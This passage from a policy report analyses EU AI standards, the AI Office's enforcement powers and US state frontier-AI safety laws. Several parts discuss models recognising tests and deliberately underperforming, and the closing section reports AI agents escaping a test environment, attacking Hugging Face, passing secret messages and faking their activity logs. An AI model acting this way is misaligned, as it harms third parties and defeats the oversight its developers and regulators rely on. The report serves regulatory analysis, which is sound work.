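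These are good arguments for choosing the measure separately for each use, but they don't show that the provider should choose it. A public authority could pick one measure for hiring and another for medical screening, and leave the provider to meet them.

Deman argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical matter and leaves existing EU equality law to determine what counts as discrimination. That law covers direct and indirect discrimination, which are roughly equivalent to disparate treatment and disparate impact. On this view, the standard was not meant to decide what is fair, and a presumption of conformity with the AI Act would be no defence to a discrimination claim. This limits the damage a weak standard could do. But someone has to bring the claim, and the Dutch families could not understand the decisions against them well enough to exercise their rights.

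### Who sets the limit on risk

The risk-management draft, prEN 18228, is more explicit about who decides. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry version from May, defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity, and covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider works through it roughly as follows:

1. Management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable.
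2. The provider sets criteria for each risk that will remain after its precautions, and for all of them together.
3. It identifies hazards, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates the risks.
4. It compares the risks with its criteria, adds controls where they are too high, and tests the result.
5. It collects information once the system is in use, and acts on what it finds.

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two vendors sell hiring tools for the same job. One lets its tool's rate of wrongly rejecting able applicants be up to 2 percentage points higher for any group than for the best-treated group. The other allows a gap of 10 points. Among 1,000 able applicants from the worst-treated group, the first limit permits 20 extra wrongful rejections and the second permits 100. Both limits are objective,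 and both vendors could complete every step in the draft.

The draft does place some restraints on providers. They must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a provider whose competitors all manage 2 points would struggle to defend a limit of 10. The criteria are also part of the management requirements, which come before the risk analysis. This should make it harder to choose a limit after seeing the results, although the draft also provides for updating the criteria. One annex discusses how to set criteria for interferences with fundamental rights, and another discusses the evidence for the criteria. Both annexes are "informative", meaning they give guidance, so a provider can conform to the standard without following them.

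The drafters' main reason is that they were adapting established product-safety practice, in which the maker judges risk against the product's intended purpose because the same error rate may be trivial in one use and intolerable in another. The draft also leaves room for other standards or regulations to impose specific methods on particular systems. Its annex on rights has a section on how their protection varies, and this variation would also make a single figure for the whole of Europe hard to defend. The legislators had themselves left the question open, since Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not specify who judges it.

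The draft still leaves the provider to decide the contested question of where to set the limit. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider that followed the correct procedure but set a lenient limit could claim the presumption of conformity, and a regulator would have to prove the limit wrong. For a hiring tool, the Act also lets the provider do its own conformity assessment, so the same company would set the limit, run the test and declare that it had passed.

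This method suits physical safety better than it suits rights. An engineer can accept a small chance that a part will fail, but a court does not excuse discrimination because it was rare; it asks whether the treatment was justified. The draft already requires providers to write down their criteria. Making them publish those criteria would be a modest improvement, because regulators, customers and rejected applicants could then compare the 2-point vendor with the 10-point one.

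### Missed deadlines and later start dates

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed an extended one in August 2025. In October their technical boards agreed to the exceptional measures described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would give final comments. If a draft then passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish it. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

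CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as a temporary response to urgent demand and stressed that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. However, when they skip the formal vote, they defer comments to the next version, so a valid objection might not change the text that first acquires legal force.

The legislators then postponed some of the Act's own dates. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission proposed a package of simpler digital rules on 19 November 2025. The Council and Parliament adopted the part on AI, known as the AI Omnibus, on 29 May 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the Act's general start date, and duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The public will therefore wait longer for the law's protection. According to the European Parliament's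 note, one reason for the delay was the missing standards, which two private bodies had not finished on time.

The table gives the latest status of the main texts. Apart from those from ETUC and DIN, the dates come from the Swedish standards body SIS (2026) and two iTeh Standards catalogue entries, *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and *prEN 18282* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
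| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry opened in May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | English draft issued in November 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry opened on 28 May 2026 |
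| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due at the Commission in early 2026, before enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026 |

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to citation, including the failed vote. At that pace, the Commission would cite the bias standard in about November 2027, a few weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin. It could be cited sooner if the draft passes at the first attempt. Either way, companies will probably have to design their systems before they know the final text.

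### Private committees and public law

The EU has relied on standards bodies to work out the details of its product laws since 1985, but fundamental rights are a newer subject for them. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge".

The recipient was Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that a few large technology companies dominated JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, and to ensure a balanced membership, as it must for its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*,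 states that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and rights protection.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support part of the complaint. *James Elliott* (2016) held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned two organisations that had asked the Commission for the text of certain harmonised standards. The court found an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because they form part of EU law and people should have free access to the law.

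Neither judgment settles who may see a standard while it is being drafted. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a draft has no legal effect before citation, and that disclosing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. Anjinho replied in April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the court had not taken a position on agendas, minutes and participants.

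Drafts are for sale, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German edition of prEN 18228 from €173.40, with a two-month public enquiry. That price would be negligible for a large company but might matter to a small charity, especially one that wanted to read all seven texts. The Commission's position also means that the public gets free access when the text is already law and the main chance to change it has passed.

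Industry's influence in JTC 21 is harder to establish than either side suggests. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The Commission has no official figures and relies on a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. Civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the respondents, but their share of all eligible participants could be as low as 38% if the 49 who didn't answer all worked for industry. Headcounts also don't measure the advantage of a company that can pay staff to attend every meeting for years.

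Other interests are also represented. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU pays for much of this through grants averaging €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, which cover all their standards work. The Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

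The Commission's first defence is that turning legal requirements into specifications takes people who build AI systems, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for its expert groups would exclude them. This is a fair answer to the demand for those rules, but not to the demand for disclosure, since publishing an engineer's employer excludes nobody. On disclosure, the Commission mainly replied that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

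Defenders also appeal to consensus, because companies are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Consensus works well when the participants want the same thing, such as parts that fit together. On bias, Davis and Schmidt describe a dilemma that others have raised. A standards body can settle the moral questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek agreement among people whose interests differ, which may be impossible. A committee that couldn't agree would probably write a scope much like the draft's, which refers back to each company's specification.

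Review by the Commission is a stronger safeguard. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a substitute for EN 18286, partly because the two rest on different ideas of risk. However, it says that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the law and meets the legal objectives. An acceptable error rate for a hiring tool looks like technical content, but it is also a judgement about how much unfairness people should tolerate. Officials could approve the procedure in prEN 18228 even if no one in public office has considered the limits that companies set under it.

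Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, recorded in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their work, but encouraged it to press them for more transparency and suggested how. The decision doesn't resolve the larger objection that private committees are the wrong place to decide questions about rights.

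As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act, for instance when harmonised standards are late or don't adequately address fundamental rights. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed a reform of European standard-setting that would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

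Writing a full set of specifications would take technical staff and time, and the Commission has shown little interest in doing so. It seems more realistic for the Commission to accept JTC 21's methods for finding and measuring bias, and to write a short specification that sets the measure and the limit for a few uses, starting with hiring. Companies would still design the tests, but officials who answer to the Parliament would decide how many able applicants a tool may wrongly reject.

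## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models and the AI Office's powers

The EU has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so it relies on a code of practice that developers can choose to sign. The legal duties behind the code are compulsory, and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

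### Which models carry the extra duties

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of all general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

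Article 56 provides for codes of practice to help developers meet these duties. The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. The law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the code's chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter to Article 55.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, though its developer can contest this. Nine independent experts led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, assuming that only about 5 to 15 developers would have to follow it. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption,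 or also using measures of capability.

### One model's route through the safety chapter

A developer that has signed the code must finalise a Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before releasing a new frontier model. The framework sets out how the company assesses risks and which ones it will accept. The developer must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

The developer then identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The chapter defines loss of control as the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and says such risks "may emerge from misalignment with human intent or values", among other causes. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental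 rights.

For each risk, the developer tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be in words, such as "moderate". The testers must work at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse the model would. They must also guard against deception, which the chapter defines broadly to include a model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. The results should be a fair guide to behaviour outside the test, but a developer may support this by documenting how the test differs from real use, which falls well short of proof.

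The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For example, a developer might set a cyber tier at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, and list the safeguards it would need at that point. The developer must leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or users get around safeguards. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. If the model is already on sale, the developer may have to restrict or recall it.

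Safeguards might include filtering the training data, monitoring outputs or releasing the model to a few vetted users first. The developer must also protect the model from theft, and the chapter specifies that the potential attackers include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

The developer should give the AI Office a model report by the release date, with the test results, its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office has an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months. It publishes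 a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release, unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that passed the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. After release, evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms improve on those of METR's October review, which Anthropic could veto.

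The deadline for a developer's first report of an incident depends on the harm, and it runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

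The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports go to the authorities, so others may still hear of an incident from the company first. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained after the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

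### Misalignment and bias in the appendices

An appendix lists ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. They include "misalignment with human intent", "misalignment with human values", "discriminatory bias" and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have.

The chapter sets no threshold for any of these propensities. The developer has to consider them when it identifies risks, test for those relevant to a particular risk, and describe the model's propensities in its report. It must define its tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A developer could therefore complete every step without setting a maximum rate of deception or cheating.

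The chapter still treats misalignment more firmly than bias, because it names misalignment as a cause of loss of control, a risk that every signatory must assess. It covers bias only if the developer decides that bias creates a systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. A developer could argue that stereotyping fails the first condition because small, old models do it too. The best counter-argument is that a frontier model could carry the same bias into thousands of employers' decisions, but the risk would still have to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Unlawful discrimination might also trigger the 15-day reporting rule, though only after it has caused harm.

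The chapter gives officials one useful way to check alignment by requiring the model report to specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office could test the released model against that report. However, the developer writes the report, and the chapter doesn't specify how often the model has to follow it.

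### Who signed and what it changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

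The Act's duties are the same for Meta as for OpenAI. A signatory gains a ready-made way to show compliance, and the European Commission (2025) tells developers that they can rely on it. This is much weaker than a presumption of conformity. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a developer who followed it had broken the law.

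In practice, signatories and other developers differ mostly in how much scrutiny they face. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other developers to expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. That gives a company a reason to sign, but a fairly weak one if the Office has too few people to send many extra requests and read the replies. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

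The code's main advantage over a harmonised standard is speed. Drafting it took nine months, whereas 41 months passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the citation of the first one. The Commission appointed chairs, who took comments from developers, civil society and independent experts over several drafts and decided what to change. National standards bodies did not have to vote to approve the text. However, the code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard, and a small group of appointed experts had a great deal of influence over its content.

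The drafters also tried to keep the text from becoming outdated. It often requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the required standard should rise as testing improves, without an amendment. They wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### The AI Office's powers

The obligations took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. It now has four main powers:

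| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information from the developer |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to it |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

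The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine. The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding.

The European Commission's rights of access go further than any METR has had. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand source code, model weights and the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs. It can demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to keep its tests confidential.

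Under the same regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. Ordinarily, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The Office's experience in the spring shows why it needed more than dialogue. OpenAI gave it access to a new model, but Anthropic was still under pressure to grant EU institutions access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A Commission spokesperson could then only point to the powers due in August.

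### First uses

By 26 August, the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Such a broad first round gives the AI Office a baseline for comparing developers and means it isn't only reacting to scandals.

The AI Office pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder for information after agents from both companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One security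 question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies in November for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These are good questions for an alignment regulator because they concern what models did and whether similar incidents would be noticed in future.

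*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The lack of fines so far isn't a sign of weakness. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases against platforms produced a fine in the first year.

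However, the companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models before their release, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

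A developer could argue that it never chose to test in the real world. The Commission's best answer may be that the developer's risk assessment was at fault, as people familiar with the matter suggested to Bloomberg. The code supports this reading, because signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act. If the exemption covers escapes, the EU's rules would exclude some of the clearest evidence of misalignment so far, and legislators would have to amend them.

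### Do developers grade themselves?

In November 2026 the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they backed a new international body and asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code. They wanted the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, such as those about evaluation results and computation used.

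The objection is largely right. The developer defines the tiers, designs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluator and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office sees the developer's full reasoning but depends on the developer for most of the evidence.

The code requires model reports to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. Five samples are too few to reliably reveal infrequent misbehavior. If a model misbehaved in 5% of runs, the chance that five samples would include at least one bad run is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and 299 if the rate were 1%. The code lets the Office request more samples, and the Office should do so routinely for evaluations of loss-of-control risk.

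Opponents of stricter rules usually argue that fixed thresholds would soon be out of date. The 10^25 presumption is good evidence for this, since its implementers expected it to stop singling out the most advanced models within a few years. Capability tests also become outdated quickly. Letting developers set their own tiers avoids writing fixed thresholds into law and draws on the knowledge of the people who understand the models best. Because the Office receives every signatory's framework, it can also identify a company whose tiers are much laxer than its competitors'.

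But the reply is much weaker for limits on misconduct. A capability threshold goes out of date because models get stronger, but greater capability doesn't justify more deception of users or more attacks on strangers' computers. Testers would have to replace the test as models learned to recognise it, but the permitted rate of misconduct could stay the same or fall. The pace of change also doesn't explain why the developer should choose the limit, since a public authority could set it and revise it every year.

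The AI Office may already be able to recommend a few common propensity tests, and a maximum rate for each, without reopening the code, because the chapter provides that signatories will interpret it in accordance with the Office's guidance. A developer would probably object that guidance can't add duties to the Act, and a court might agree. Even so, if the Office published a limit, a developer with a laxer one would have to explain the difference.

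### Can the AI Office check the answers?

Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. In July, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100. They also urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which recruits in California, hires quickly and pays technical staff well above normal government rates.

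By a rough calculation, repeating developers' evaluations would occupy most of a staff of 40. Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and the Office wants to repeat one evaluation for each of the four compulsory risks on every model. That makes 120 evaluations. The chapter treats 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most evaluations, so a team of three would spend 60 person-days on each. The total is 7,200 person-days, or a full year's work for about 33 people. That would leave about seven people to read model reports, follow up incidents and prepare any case that could survive in court.

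The Office can't repeat every evaluation, but it could repeat a random sample. If it repeated one in ten, and a developer had misreported ten of them, the chance of catching at least one would be about 65%. With fines in the billions, that should deter a company from inventing results. Sampling would help less when a developer reported its results honestly but the model had recognised the test, because the model might recognise the Office's version too. To deal with that, the Office needs people who can design new tests and examine a model's internal activity, and every frontier developer wants to hire the same people.

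A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, and on 9 October it held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes that the AI Office may refuse. The Commission can also hire evaluators, but when it judges their independence it must consider any contract they had with a developer in the previous twelve months. This precaution is reasonable, but it may count against some of the most experienced candidates, since organisations such as METR learned much of what they know by working with developers.

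The AI Office may learn the most from people inside the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on another company's model. An employee who knows that a developer left a bad result out of its report could save the Office months of testing.

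## California, New York and Illinois: company safety plans with legal force

Signing the EU's code is voluntary, but three American states require the largest developers to write their own safety plans and can fine developers that don't follow them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

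### The shared template

The three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with less revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety plan.

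The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
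- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* describes the definitions in the other two states as virtually identical. None of the three definitions covers fairness. They cover misalignment only when it could cause harm on this scale, so an agent that lied to thousands of customers about their refunds would probably not be covered.

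A large developer's main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results. It sends the state separate summaries about internal use, normally every three months.

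The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties, and in whether they protect whistleblowers and require audits:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
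| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

These penalties are small. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be €15 million. A state could seek penalties for several violations at once, but it would need a great many for the total to matter to a company that earns tens of billions.

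The whistleblower protection is also narrow. Illinois protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In California, late amendments restricted who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), and a State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. A programmer on a product team who discovered that the company had skipped a safety test might have to rely on general employment law.

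### The company writes the rule

The state can penalise a developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about risk or breaking its own framework, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Penalising a developer for breaking its framework gives the company's promises legal force, but also means that how strict the law is depends on what each company has promised.

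Suppose company A promises not to release any model that disables its own monitoring in more than one test run in 1,000. Company B promises to give loss-of-control risks appropriate weight. Both then release models that disable monitoring in one run in 100. Company A has broken the law and company B probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous.

At least one real framework, xAI's, resembles company B's. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it "barebones" and says it describes xAI's risk practices in cursory and general terms. Bullock thinks it still complies with SB 53, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

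OpenAI made more specific promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These match the EU code's four compulsory risks, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both California's and the EU's rules in mind. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has since accused OpenAI of breaking its promises, because it published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra.

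OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that document doesn't assess loss of control. If so, either OpenAI assigned the tiers and SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results, or it didn't assign them and broke its own framework. The Midas Project would have had much less to check in a plan as general as xAI's, so a cautious lawyer would advise the next developer to promise less.

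A developer can also weaken a promise it has already made. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. A developer could apparently relax a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it, and explain the change some weeks later.

Supporters of this approach argue that nobody yet knows what the rule should be. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, and that the frameworks and incident reports should give lawmakers the information they need to write better rules. A company can also replace an outdated test in its framework within weeks, while a legislature might take years. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had to publish its plan. A company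 that relaxes its limits must also do so publicly and give reasons.

These are good reasons to begin with company plans, but the plans don't have to be vague. A legislature could let developers choose their tests and still require each framework to name, for every kind of catastrophic risk, a test, a result that triggers action, and the action to be taken. Companies A and B would then both have made promises that a court could enforce. New York's regulator has some power to write detailed rules and might try this, although Bullock doubts that a state financial agency can regulate California's software companies with much rigour.

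### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience with experts in the safety of frontier models.

The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

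The auditor's report must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the methods used and the information reviewed;
- the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The attorney general may therefore have to decide whether to sue with less evidence than the auditor saw, while the EU's AI Office normally gets the full documents.

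The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its plan. If the plan includes a test for loss of control, the auditor can check that the company ran it and reported the result honestly. But the act doesn't require the auditor to test the model or judge whether the company's limits are safe. The auditor may recommend better ways of ensuring compliance, but need not recommend a stricter plan, so Company B could pass every year. In its October review of Anthropic, METR took on the harder question of whether the evidence justified the company's conclusion about risk.

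The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has published a claim that its model poses little such risk, an auditor checking compliance with this rule would have to look at the evidence for the claim. But the act exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a developer that was careful but wrong would still comply. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor has no clear mandate to look for unreported ones.

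Annual audits may also come too late. The three OpenAI releases that the Midas Project criticised came out between June and September 2026, so one audit might cover several models that customers were already using. An auditor would probably still have caught missing risk tiers, which are easy to check for.

Bullock worries most that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors would then compete to cause their clients the least trouble, and Illinois has no explicit power to write rules that would stop them. California lawmakers have also introduced bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. OpenAI backed the bills in September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

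### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

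METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in August. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The agents also faked parts of their activity logs. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, both of which a regulator would want to know.

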